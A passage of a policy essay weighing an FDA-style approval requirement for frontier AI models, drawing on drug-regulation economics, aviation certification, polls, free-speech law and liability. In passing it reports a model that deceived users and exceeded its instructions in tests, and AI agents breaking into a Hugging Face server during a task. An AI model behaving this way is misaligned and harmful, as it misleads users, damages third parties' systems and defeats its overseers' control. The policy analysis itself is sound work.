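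The model also takes the flow of applications as given, but real firms decide what to submit partly by predicting what the regulator will do. Carpenter expects considerable uncertainty to remain even when firms do this, because if they submitted only good products, the regulator would stop checking carefully and firms would start submitting bad ones.

### Reputation and caution

The regulator in this model fears an error it could legally correct because the error could damage its reputation. The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide helped it win wider powers in 1962. According to Carpenter, a good reputation brings an agency public support, more discretion from politicians, protection from attack and help in recruiting staff. His book *Reputation and Power* (2010) develops the argument through the FDA's history and describes reputation as a set of beliefs held by different audiences, including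 companies, doctors, scientists, patients and Congress.

These audiences can want different things. A visible drug disaster makes the agency more cautious, but organised patients can draw just as much attention to delay. AIDS activists besieged the FDA's headquarters while it was reviewing the drug ddI, and the agency approved it quickly. When activists objected to the price of another AIDS drug, AZT, they protested at the New York Stock Exchange instead, and the manufacturer cut the annual price from $8,000 to $6,400. People with a disease that has no such movement may wait just as long without public attention.

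An agency's reputation makes it cautious, but also makes its approval valuable to buyers. An agency that approved everything quickly would save time but give buyers less reason to trust its approval. *Embattled Past, Uncertain Future*, a review of the FDA's history, lists polarisation, the pandemic and falling trust in political institutions among the challenges to the agency's standing.

### What the 1962 amendments cost

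The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure the cost of stricter approval, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The number of new drugs introduced in the United States fell from more than 40 a year in the decade or so before the 1962 amendments to about 16 a year in the eight years after. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without the new law, and attributed the shortfall to the law. He then used sales data to estimate what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients, and subtracted the small amount he judged patients had saved by not buying ineffective drugs. He estimated that the net cost was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on everything Americans spent on prescription drugs.

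Comparing drug development before and after a law can't easily separate the law's effects from other changes at the time. Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more careful, and chemists may already have found the easier drugs. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas therefore compared the United States with Britain, which had no similar effectiveness rule for most of the 1960s. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the decade and about threefold in Britain. If the American decline would otherwise have matched Britain's, the amendments roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, and other causes explain much of the decline.

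Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is also open to doubt. It uses doctors' willingness to prescribe a drug as a guide to its value, although Congress had acted because doctors often lacked the evidence to judge that value. After 1962 the FDA reviewed the effectiveness of products already on sale, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective, which is hard to reconcile with the view that ineffective drugs were a minor problem. Carpenter and colleagues add that such cost-benefit studies omit the value of letting doctors prescribe the remaining drugs with more confidence. They didn't put a figure on that value, so the objection shows that Peltzman may have overestimated the net cost but not by how much.

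### Faster review

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for deadlines. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), by Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt, Adrian Gottschalk and Eric Sun, calculates how much sooner drugs reached the market and uses sales to value the extra time. By its estimate, companies gained $7 billion to $11 billion and consumers $7 billion to $20 billion, together equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. It puts the harm at no more than 56,000 years of life, based on drugs that companies submitted under the new system and that later left the market for safety reasons.

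The larger figures are dollar gains, including the companies' profits, converted into years of life at $100,000 each, so they don't count lives actually saved. The gain to consumers alone is equivalent to 70,000 to 200,000 years of life, which still exceeds the estimated harm. But the estimate of harm covers only drugs that were later withdrawn, so it leaves out injuries from those that stayed on sale. The FDA also hired more reviewers under the reform, so the reform's success doesn't show that the agency could have reviewed drugs faster with the same staff, or on weaker evidence, with as little harm.

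Deadlines may also have caused problems. Carpenter, Zucker and the physician Jerry Avorn examined new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004, as Harvard Magazine reported. Their 2008 article estimated that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal as drugs approved at other times. The estimate is very imprecise because withdrawals are rare (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8), and FDA staff disputed the data. The direction of the result fits the stopping model, in which a deadline can force a decision while waiting still has value.

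Medical devices allow a more direct comparison, because the European Union has required less testing than the United States. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town used this difference to estimate the value of the information from testing and the cost of obtaining it. The data on coronary stents suggested that doctors learned something valuable from the stricter American tests. Grennan and Town estimated that the American requirements were close to the level that would do the most good overall, and that Europe would benefit from more testing. This is some of the best evidence for the buyer-confidence argument, though it covers only one kind of device.

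### Promises after approval

A regulator could shorten the wait by approving a drug on early evidence and requiring further studies later, but companies have a poor record of completing such studies. Carpenter and Ezell report that, of the 85 commitments from 2008, companies had fulfilled 31 per cent after five years and another 9 per cent were under FDA review. The remaining 51 were neither fulfilled nor under review, although some may not yet have been due.

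Before approval, a company that fails to finish a study can't sell the drug. Afterwards, it has revenue from the drug, and the study might reveal something that reduces sales. The regulator can threaten to withdraw the drug, but doing so would take a treatment away from patients who rely on it and draw attention to the agency's decision to approve it. The AI Now Institute likewise finds that the FDA's influence over companies peaks just before a product enters the market and drops sharply afterwards.

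### Beyond medicines

The buyer-confidence model was partly a response to proposals for a financial regulator that would review mortgages and credit cards before sale. Mortgages fit one part of the argument well, because most people take out only a few in a lifetime and may discover a bad term years later, so they can learn little by trial and error. But drug trials work best when the harm to one patient doesn't depend on how many others take the drug, and a test on a few hundred borrowers wouldn't show what happens when millions hold the same mortgage and house prices fall.

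The early-entrant result could apply more widely. Carpenter suggests that a town might license its first microbrewery more readily than its tenth Italian restaurant, since local people who want wine with dinner already have somewhere to go. The argument for waiting is stronger for a product that buyers can copy and keep than for one that a regulator can withdraw before it does lasting damage.

The cost estimates are much harder to transfer to AI because they reflect the length of drug trials, the price of drugs and the value of treating disease sooner. The drug industry also benefits from regulation. Eisenberg points out in *Reexamining Drug Regulation from the Perspective of Innovation Policy* that FDA rules prolong companies' exclusive rights to sell their products and protect them from parallel imports. An industry without those protections would have less to offset the cost of testing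 and delay.

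## The case for requiring approval before a frontier model is released

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, called for requiring companies to convince a federal regulator that their AI products are safe before releasing them. He said on a podcast that drug companies have to do about a billion dollars' worth of work to persuade the FDA, and that this "seems like the very least we should have for AI" (Entrepreneur, *He Helped Create Modern AI*).

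Hinton does not want AI development to stop. According to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he considers AI too valuable in science, medicine and education to give up, but thinks governments may have only a year or two to prepare. Huxiu traces the proposal to a closed briefing for US senators, where Hinton agreed with a suggestion to treat AI like medicines. By November he was proposing an international authority, to which companies would submit evidence comparing a model's expected benefits with its possible harms, according to an interview described in Libnanews' *AI: Hinton calls for pre-distribution controls*. Reports of his October remarks mention only a national regulator and proof of safety.

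Hinton's billion-dollar figure would change the incentives described earlier. If evaluations cost $1 billion instead of $10 million, a developer hoping to earn $10 billion from a dangerous model would apply only if its chance of approval were above 10 per cent, so a much less accurate test would be enough to deter it. But Hinton was describing drugs, and estimates of that size usually include money spent on drugs that failed.

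### Why supporters distrust the developer's own judgement

The manufacturer's control laboratory tested the 1937 elixir for flavour, appearance and fragrance before it was shipped, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models. A company that chooses its own tests can miss the danger without lying to anyone. It may also rush them. *Certified Safe* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to speed through testing of a model to meet a launch date.

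In autumn 2026 OpenAI postponed a model after its own tests found that the model deceived users and went beyond its instructions, Entrepreneur reported. Opponents of a veto can cite this as evidence that companies sometimes hold models back without a law requiring it. Supporters answer that the public learned of the danger and escaped it only because one company chose to act, and that a rival with less money or a weaker position might have chosen differently.

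Supporters also argue that the people who would suffer most from an accident have no say in the decision. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $1 billion but carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that costs other people $200 billion. The expected harm is $2 billion, twice the profit. Liability should make the developer take that harm into account, but a company can't pay more than it owns. A developer worth $50 billion would have an expected liability of only $500 million, so it would still expect to profit from the release.

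Fines have the same limit and are usually much smaller. If a company expects a $1 billion profit and faces a 50% chance of a $100 million fine, the fine reduces its expected profit by $50 million, which it can treat as a cost of business. A refusal removes the whole profit, so supporters want the regulator to act just before sale, when the AI Now Institute found that the FDA has the most influence.

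Some harms can't be reversed once a model is released. In 1937 the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists after the poisonous Elixir Sulfanilamide and recovered the 234 gallons that remained. No agency could recover a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, once people have copied them. *Certified Safe* points out that a thief who obtains those numbers is in the same position as someone who spent hundreds of millions of dollars training the model. This argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can withdraw it in minutes, although that won't undo an attack already carried out with it.

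*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, gives technical reasons for acting before release. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model can do, so they may not notice a dangerous capability until the public is using it. They also can't reliably stop users from getting round a model's safeguards. Dangerous capabilities can then spread quickly through theft, publication or imitation. The paper treats licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, alongside stronger powers for supervisors, and suggests subsidies to help smaller companies comply.

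Anderljung has since refined the standard that such a licence might enforce. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Anderljung accept that risk estimates are not yet reliable enough to settle whether a company should release a model. They recommend that companies decide mainly by what the model can do, and use risk estimates to help choose which capabilities should trigger action. A regulator following this advice could assess each model more easily, but someone would still have to judge how dangerous each capability is.

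### The burden of proof

Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop studied the FDA for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London. In *Safe Before Sale* (2023), they argue that AI developers should have to prove their models safe. They note that the FDA can inspect a drug company's data, processes and systems at will. Without that power, a regulator sees only what the developer chooses to send. *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), which Stein wrote with Milan Gandhi and others, argues that governments should be directly involved in evaluating the most advanced models.

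The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the tests leave a 30 per cent chance that a model is seriously harmful. An authority that must prove harm before it can act will probably fail to do so, and the model will stay on sale. A regulator using the earlier nine-to-one weighting would refuse the model, because 30 per cent is well above its limit. If evaluations of frontier models are often this inconclusive, the burden of proof will decide more cases than the test results do.

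A veto over release alone would not have stopped the incident that added urgency to Hinton's call, because it happened during a test. Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’* recounts that earlier in 2026, AI agents working on a task for OpenAI broke into a server belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### A full design

*Certified Safe* bases its proposal mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) process for certifying new types of aircraft. The proposed agency, a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy, would review any model whose developer plans to train it with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. This threshold comes from President Biden's executive order, and no model had reached it in 2024. Developers can estimate how many operations a model will require before training begins. The agency could also review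 models just below the threshold or with unusual designs.

| Phase | What the developer supplies | What the agency decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Planned computing power | Whether the model needs review |
| Before training | Design, training data, schedule, forecasts of capability, safety measures and site security | Whether training may begin |
| Training | Test results from intermediate versions, a plan for the final tests and the finished model | Which safety requirements apply, and whether the test plan can show that the model meets them |
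| Compliance | Results of the final tests | Whether the developer may release the model, and on what conditions |
| After release | Continuing safety and security measures | Whether to order a recall |

Before training, the developer must forecast the model's performance at several points during training, with a margin of error, and explain its reasoning. It then tests the model at each point. If the results fall outside the margin, it must revise its forecasts and may have to strengthen its security. A board of outside experts and agency officials can pause training in extreme cases. The developer does best by giving its honest estimate, because forecasting too high means paying for security it doesn't need and forecasting too low risks a pause.

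While a model is being trained, the agency lists the requirements for its release, and the developer plans tests to show that the model meets each one. The FAA's requirements for aircraft are very specific. Emergency lights, for example, must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. A new kind of aircraft also gets its own special conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32. A model meant for the public might have to keep its rate of harmful answers on a social bias test below a set level. If training showed that a model could browse the internet unaided, the agency might add a condition that it obey websites' limits on automated visitors.

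A long list of precise requirements can lead to safe models being refused. If a safe model faces 50 independent tests, each with a 1 per cent chance of wrongly failing it, it will pass all 50 only about 60 per cent of the time. Letting the developer repeat failed tests would reduce these wrongful refusals, but would also give dangerous models more chances to pass. *Certified Safe* warns of a different problem, that a very specific list can miss something important while giving an illusion of safety, and suggests that early versions rely more on broad principles.

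Under this design, the developer produces the evidence and the agency verifies it, with wide powers to inspect and to bring in independent experts. The proposal cites the safety record of American commercial flying in support of its aviation model. As of 2024, there had been only two deaths since 2010, on more than ten million flights a year. That record also depends heavily on pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation. Aviation also shows the danger of a regulator relying too heavily on the applicant. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

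Within the approval process, the agency penalizes developers mostly by delaying them. It can pause training, postpone approval when a developer misses an agreed deadline, or refuse approval altogether. After release it could order a recall, much as the FAA grounded a version of the 737 MAX in 2024. A model that earns $10 billion a year brings in more than $800 million a month, so even a short delay may cost its developer more than most fines would. But delay punishes only developers that take part in the process. A developer could lie about its computing power, use an unapproved model inside the company, falsify its results, or release a different model from the one the agency approved.

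*Certified Safe* argues for requiring approval only if others do certain work first. Most urgently, researchers need better evaluations and better ways to detect large training runs, and policymakers need to begin specifying what makes a model ready for release. By the time approval begins, the government should also protect whistleblowers at AI companies, guard the secrets that applicants hand over, and find ways to limit the burden on developers.

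An approval requirement would also need a better trigger than computing power. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters, and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it on a widely used test. As training methods improve, a dangerous model could fall below a fixed compute threshold, and larger budgets will push a growing number of ordinary models above it.

### Would a veto build a science of evaluation?

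Supporters of approval argue that requiring it would improve AI evaluations, even if they aren't yet good enough, because a developer that can't sell a model without convincing evidence has a strong reason to pay for better tests. The improvements might accumulate as they do in aviation. When a new aircraft design raises a new safety question, the FAA and the manufacturer have to devise a test for it. The FAA also publishes guidance on ways to meet its common requirements, so later applicants don't have to start from scratch.

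The central methods of the clinical trial came from outside the FDA, although supporters often cite the trial as a science that regulation created. The statistician Ronald Fisher developed randomised experiments for agriculture in the 1920s. Austin Bradford Hill used random allocation in a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis, which Britain's Medical Research Council published in 1948. In 1954 an American charity paid for a trial in which hundreds of thousands of children received either a polio vaccine or a placebo. All this came before the 1962 amendments. Until then, the FDA had only 60 days to block a drug it thought unsafe and, as *Certified Safe* notes, could not test or verify effectiveness.

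The FDA's veto over new drugs made controlled trials routine after 1962, and in 1970 the agency defined in detail what counted as an adequate and well-controlled study. It also found many ineffective products already on sale, which suggests that companies had done little of this testing voluntarily, even though randomised trials had been available for well over a decade.

The history of drug regulation is therefore good evidence that a veto can spread and standardise a testing method, but much weaker evidence that it can create one. By the time Congress required proof that drugs were effective, medicine already had a method that many scientists trusted. A veto over AI might come before evaluators have anything comparable. Developers would then have a reason to pay for research into tests, but also to favour tests their models could pass. An agency that made an early test compulsory might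 find that test hard to replace once companies had built their products around it.

### What Americans tell pollsters

In a January 2023 Monmouth University poll, 55 per cent of American respondents favoured having a federal agency regulate AI much as the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices, while 41 per cent were opposed. More recent polls have covered the most powerful models in particular.

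The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours stricter regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. AIPI told respondents that some officials fear red tape and slower innovation, while others think advanced models may need a review "similar to how new drugs are reviewed before they go on the market" (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Respondents then chose between two approaches. Under "light-touch oversight", the government would rely mostly on companies to test their own models and step in mainly after problems occurred. Under "safety review", the government would create a formal review process for the most advanced models "before they can be widely released".

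Respondents favoured safety review by 68 per cent to 20, with 12 per cent unsure. Support was 76 per cent among Democrats, 64 per cent among Republicans and 63 per cent among independents. The question didn't specify whether the government could refuse a model, or what would happen if the evidence were inconclusive. In a separate question, 65 per cent preferred a requirement to submit models for review before release, and 22 per cent preferred voluntary review.

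Answers like these depend heavily on the alternative offered. The same poll asked about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's. 63 per cent chose the ban when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21 per cent did when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. The 68 per cent who prefer review to light-touch oversight might also split if they could choose compulsory testing without a veto.

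In the same month, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults more directly about a veto. It reported in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) that 80 per cent supported giving the federal government authority to block the release of an AI system "found to pose a risk", and 89 per cent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. But a power to block a model after finding a risk is narrower than approval regulation, under which a developer must wait for consent even if nobody has found anything wrong. Opinion was also less settled on who should have the final say in a dispute over safety, with 49 per cent choosing the government, 16 per cent choosing the companies and 35 per cent unsure.

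In a Quinnipiac University poll that autumn, 86 per cent of Americans said they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Thirty per cent wanted to pause work on powerful systems for a safety assessment, and 47 per cent wanted to slow it for the same purpose. Yet 69 per cent also thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China in AI.

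## The case against a release veto

In September 2026 David Sacks told a G20 session on emerging technologies that an "FDA for AI" would be a disaster for the United States. Sacks was the White House AI and crypto czar until March and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026), he said that new drugs and aircraft can take years to approve, while AI companies release new models every two months. He added that an agency with power over releases would become "like a DMV for AI", referring to the American motor vehicle offices notorious for their queues. He was willing to consider more disclosure and audits, but not a rule requiring companies to wait for approval.

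### A queue for new models

Sacks credits Silicon Valley's success to "permissionless innovation", the freedom to launch a product without first asking the federal government. He doubts that the young founders of Google and Meta could have navigated an approval process. He thinks governments can regulate a product once it has succeeded and they understand its effects better. Sriram Krishnan, then the outgoing White House AI adviser, similarly said in July that a central agency would slow AI progress because companies would need "a team of lawyers" to release anything, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

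The delay a veto causes depends partly on how many reviewers the agency has. If three developers each finish a model every two months, they produce 18 a year. If the agency can review only 12 a year, 12 models will be waiting after two years, and a new applicant will wait another year. If the agency can review every model within a month of receiving it, each is released at most a month late, and each developer still releases one every two months. Sacks told Fox Business in June that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". A one-month review would reduce that lead by one month in total, however many models were reviewed, provided that developers could keep working on the next model during the review.

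The agency might take longer to write its rules than to review a model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe the usual American procedure for a significant rule. The White House budget office can take 90 days to review a draft, the public then has 30 to 60 days to comment (or 180 for a complex rule), and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final text. Together these steps can take seven months to a year, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. A developer might release three to six models in that time. Congress can exempt an agency from much of this procedure, and Mark and Scher think it should for AI.

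A statutory deadline would limit the delay for each model, but the law would also need to specify what happens if the regulator misses it. If the model goes on sale automatically, a developer may gain by submitting more documents than the agency can review in time. The deadline does little to protect the developer if the model stays off the market instead. The FDA's experience also suggests that officials may make worse decisions just before a deadline.

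Provisional approval would let a developer sell to a limited group of customers while the review continued. Drug companies often fail to finish the studies they promise after approval, so the provisional approval could expire on a fixed date unless the developer supplied the remaining evidence. This would work for a model that runs on the developer's servers, but not for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

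The speed argument is therefore strong against a review that takes years or an agency with too few staff, but weaker against a one-month review. If a month's delay costs the public $1 billion in lost benefits, the review is worth having if it reduces the chance of a $200 billion disaster by more than 0.5 percentage points. A committed supporter of permissionless innovation would reply that nobody can estimate these numbers, and that officials will notice the disaster more readily than the lost benefits.

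### Who can afford to comply

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argued early against licensing in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023). In a passage quoted by the AI Now Institute, they called proposals including licensing, mandatory audits and expanded liability "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". They were therefore also wary of alternatives to licensing that other opponents of a veto prefer.

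One reason to expect stagnation is that compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. If a review costs $20 million, a company with $100 million in revenue spends a fifth of it on one application, while a company with $40 billion spends 0.05 per cent. Waiting is also more dangerous for a company with only one product. Neel Guha and colleagues warn more generally in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that AI rules designed to serve one goal can undermine another. A veto meant to improve safety could reduce competition.

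Large AI companies have sometimes asked for such rules, as Altman did in 2023. In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower frontier development, Sacks replied that they could simply slow down. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks accused such companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and told them to stop demanding an approval process.

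A company may support regulation because it wants protection from competitors, because it believes its products are dangerous, or because it expects regulation anyway and hopes to shape it. Carpenter showed in his work on drug approval that established firms can benefit from a regulator they haven't captured, so their support alone doesn't show that a proposal is bad.

Thresholds are the usual answer to the worry about small companies. A law could exempt developers with less than, say, $500 million in annual revenue. But a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's sales, and a start-up with rich investors could train a frontier model before it had any customers. A threshold based on capability would cover that start-up, but someone would have to test each model to see whether it met the threshold. A cheap preliminary test could limit the cost to small developers.

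The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, supports a formal veto limited to the biggest models from the leading companies. The cost of review matters less for these models, since a $20 million review would add only 2 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run. A newcomer might still wait longer than a company the regulator already knows, but thresholds would spare most small firms from applying. The entrenchment argument is therefore strong against licensing the whole industry but much weaker against a veto over a few frontier models.

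### Permission as a political weapon

A government that can withhold permission can use that power to punish its critics. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues that an AI regulator would probably target politically disfavoured companies. It considers the danger especially high for AI because people use AI to express themselves.

On a podcast in November 2026, Sacks predicted more specifically that Democrats would create a federal AI department to review frontier models, and that developers would have to satisfy its concerns about "disinformation and misinformation" before release. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) quotes him as calling the result a "surveillance and censorship state". His objection depends on how officials would use the power, and a law could forbid the regulator from considering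 a model's political opinions, although officials might still give technical reasons for politically motivated decisions.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that the fear has some basis. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and its chief executive publicly defended the refusal. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked these measures. Brown (2026) reports in *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'* that Lin accepted the military could choose another supplier but found that the government had gone much further.

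The California court later ruled for Anthropic on free speech, due process and administrative law grounds, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*. It found that the government had used national security as a pretext for punishing the company for its views. In a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the designation, citing deference to military decisions during a conflict with Iran. At the time of Mondaq's account, that case was pending and the government could still appeal the California ruling.

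Opponents of a veto can point out that officials abused a power Congress had given them for another purpose. Supporters can reply that a court stopped them, and that the government doesn't need a release veto to retaliate against AI companies. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026.

Cato concedes that a process set by Congress would be better than such improvised interventions. A statute could limit the regulator to specific risks, require it to publish its reasons, and let companies appeal. Mowshowitz reports that Chilson, too, thinks informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour companies with connections.

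These protections work better against an unjustified refusal than against delay. A regulator could keep asking a disfavoured company for one more test without ever formally refusing. If a court takes a year to rule and models go out of date in a few months, the company can lose its market even if it wins the case. It may also avoid suing because it will need the same regulator's consent for its next model. The political argument is therefore decisive against a discretionary veto. A veto with clear standards is still open to abuse unless it also has short deadlines and fast appeals.

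### Models and the First Amendment

Under the First Amendment's protection of free speech, American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the case as requiring the government to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Few forecasts about an unreleased model could meet that standard.

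Whether the First Amendment limits a release veto depends on whether a model is speech. The Eternally Radical Idea's *The online 'safety' trap* describes models as expressive tools, because they reflect their developers' choices and help users create and share information. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict open models. The speech argument fits open models best, since their developers publish the weights.

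Both sides cite the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s, when the government treated encryption as a weapon and required a licence. A federal judge ruled that his source code was speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the publishing restrictions were unconstitutional. But as SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* recounts, the appeals court withdrew that opinion for a rehearing that never finished because the government loosened the rules first, leaving no final appellate ruling.

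Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* concludes that courts should usually treat AI models as tools for expression, which receive less protection than speech. It notes that, unlike source code, a model's weights (its trained parameters) are not written by humans and cannot be read by them. A model also produces statements that neither its developer nor its user believes. The article compares a safety rule to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. It accepts that courts would strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government, or a safety standard set impossibly high on purpose.

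Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) similarly argues that what a model writes is not a communication from any protected speaker, so the First Amendment gives it only the weaker protection it gives loudspeakers and listening.

Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, are less confident. They expect courts to protect text that people create with a model, and perhaps the algorithms used in training, but probably not the weights. They think approval regulation could survive even so, because courts allow some licensing of speech if it has four safeguards:

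- clear standards for granting or refusing permission
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

The last safeguard conflicts with a central feature of approval regulation, since supporters want the developer to prove that its model is safe. If courts required this safeguard, inconclusive evidence would favour release. Mark and Scher note that a licensing scheme doesn't need these safeguards if it is content-neutral, meaning that it applies regardless of what the speech says.

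A test of whether a model can break into a computer network looks fairly neutral about content, but a test for biological weapon instructions depends on what the model's answers say. A court might therefore demand a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule for the second test. Mark and Scher think preventing mass-casualty weapons could meet that standard. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups even peaceful ways to resolve disputes, without requiring the government to prove that an attack was imminent. A veto over misinformation or biased answers would be much harder to defend.

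Recent rulings settle little of this. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide go ahead, saying she was not prepared at that stage to treat its chatbot's output as speech. In March 2026 a California judge found that a law requiring developers to describe their training data was probably constitutional, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). That law gives consumers information but doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model.

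In September another judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, as Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports. The headline of Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) attributes the outcome partly to the fact that xAI waited almost three months to sue, so the ruling is little help in deciding whether image models are speech.

The free-speech argument would defeat almost any American veto if courts treated releasing a model like publishing a newspaper. If they treated models as tools, it would mainly rule out vague standards and control over opinions. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing law without waiting for the courts to decide.

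### Suing afterwards

If liability made developers pay for all the harm they caused, even a fast and fair veto would be unnecessary. Sacks argues that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies, and he lists fraud, discrimination, privacy, copyright and defective products among the matters existing law covers. The Advocates' *Freedom First* describes the method as identifying the harm and the responsible party, then applying the relevant law.

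Liability has advantages over a release veto. A court judges what a product did, so nobody has to predict its effects, and a company can be liable for a danger that no regulator thought to test for. Honest companies also don't have to wait for approval. According to Constantin, the European Union will extend strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026, so victims won't have to prove the maker was careless. But the EU doesn't rely on liability alone, because its AI Act imposes separate duties on AI developers.

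Liability is weaker when the harm exceeds what a company can pay, as in the earlier example of a $50 billion developer and a 1 per cent chance of a $200 billion disaster. Compulsory insurance could correct this. Full cover would cost at least $2 billion, twice the developer's profit, so the developer would keep the model off the market. But an insurer would need enough money to pay the claim and enough evidence to set the premium. An insurer that refused cover would be exercising a private veto over release, based on much the same evaluations a regulator would use.

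Nuclear power shows the risk of relying on insurers. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not fully cover a major reactor accident. The law capped the industry's liability, and nuclear plants still needed a government licence.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic. If a model caused $10 million of damage in an accident that had a one in 1,000 chance of costing $200 billion, a court could add $200 million to the award to reflect that risk. This would give companies a reason to be careful before a catastrophe, provided that smaller accidents came first and courts could estimate the odds, which may be no easier for them than for regulators.

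Other harms are too diffuse for a court to trace. Suppose a model helps criminals increase successful online frauds from 100,000 to 110,000, and each victim loses $2,000. The model has caused $20 million of harm, but each victim has only a one in 11 chance of being among the extra 10,000. A civil court normally requires proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss, so without other evidence every victim would lose their case. A veto might not help much either, because a 10 per cent rise in fraud would be hard to predict from tests before release. Rules for banks or better monitoring after release may work better for such harms.

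Liability is therefore a good alternative to a veto for harms that victims can trace and companies can afford to compensate. It is less adequate for rare catastrophes, but a veto could help with those only if the regulator could recognise a dangerous model before its release.

Sacks also objects that companies want approval to replace product liability, but lawmakers could require approval and still keep liability. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks many lawsuits under state law. The next year it held that FDA approval of a drug's label did not block a patient's claim that the warnings were inadequate. Congress could decide in advance which of these rules would apply to an approved AI model.

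## Why the conditions for approval regulation may not yet hold

Carpenter and Ezell ask whether a release veto could work at all, while most of its supporters and opponents argue about whether it would do more good than harm. They argue that approval regulation works for drugs because drugs and the drug industry meet certain conditions, several of which frontier AI doesn't yet meet but may later. Carpenter made much of the same argument in his January 2024 essay. Neither work takes a position on whether approval is the best way to regulate medicines.

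### Six conditions that drugs meet

- The product is identifiable. The FDA approves a molecule, and the law defines which molecules count as new.
- The firms are identifiable. Drug development is expensive, and a company that wants a patent has to claim the molecule. One company, the sponsor, submits the application and answers for the drug, even if another company discovered it.
- Tests can measure the risks. Researchers know most of the ways a drug can hurt people, such as damaging the liver, and can count the cases among large numbers of patients.
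- The regulator can see that testing takes place. A company must file with the FDA before human trials, and it runs them in clinics and hospitals that answer to other authorities as well.
- The regulator can see that development takes place. Insurers pay only for recognised treatments, so a secret drug would have few customers. Dietary supplements and home-grown cannabis show that some activity still escapes.
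- The industry's structure helps. Only a manageable number of companies work on any one disease, and doctors and other professions enforce standards of their own.

Carpenter's essay also lists agreement on how to combine and interpret experimental results, which the joint paper doesn't treat separately.

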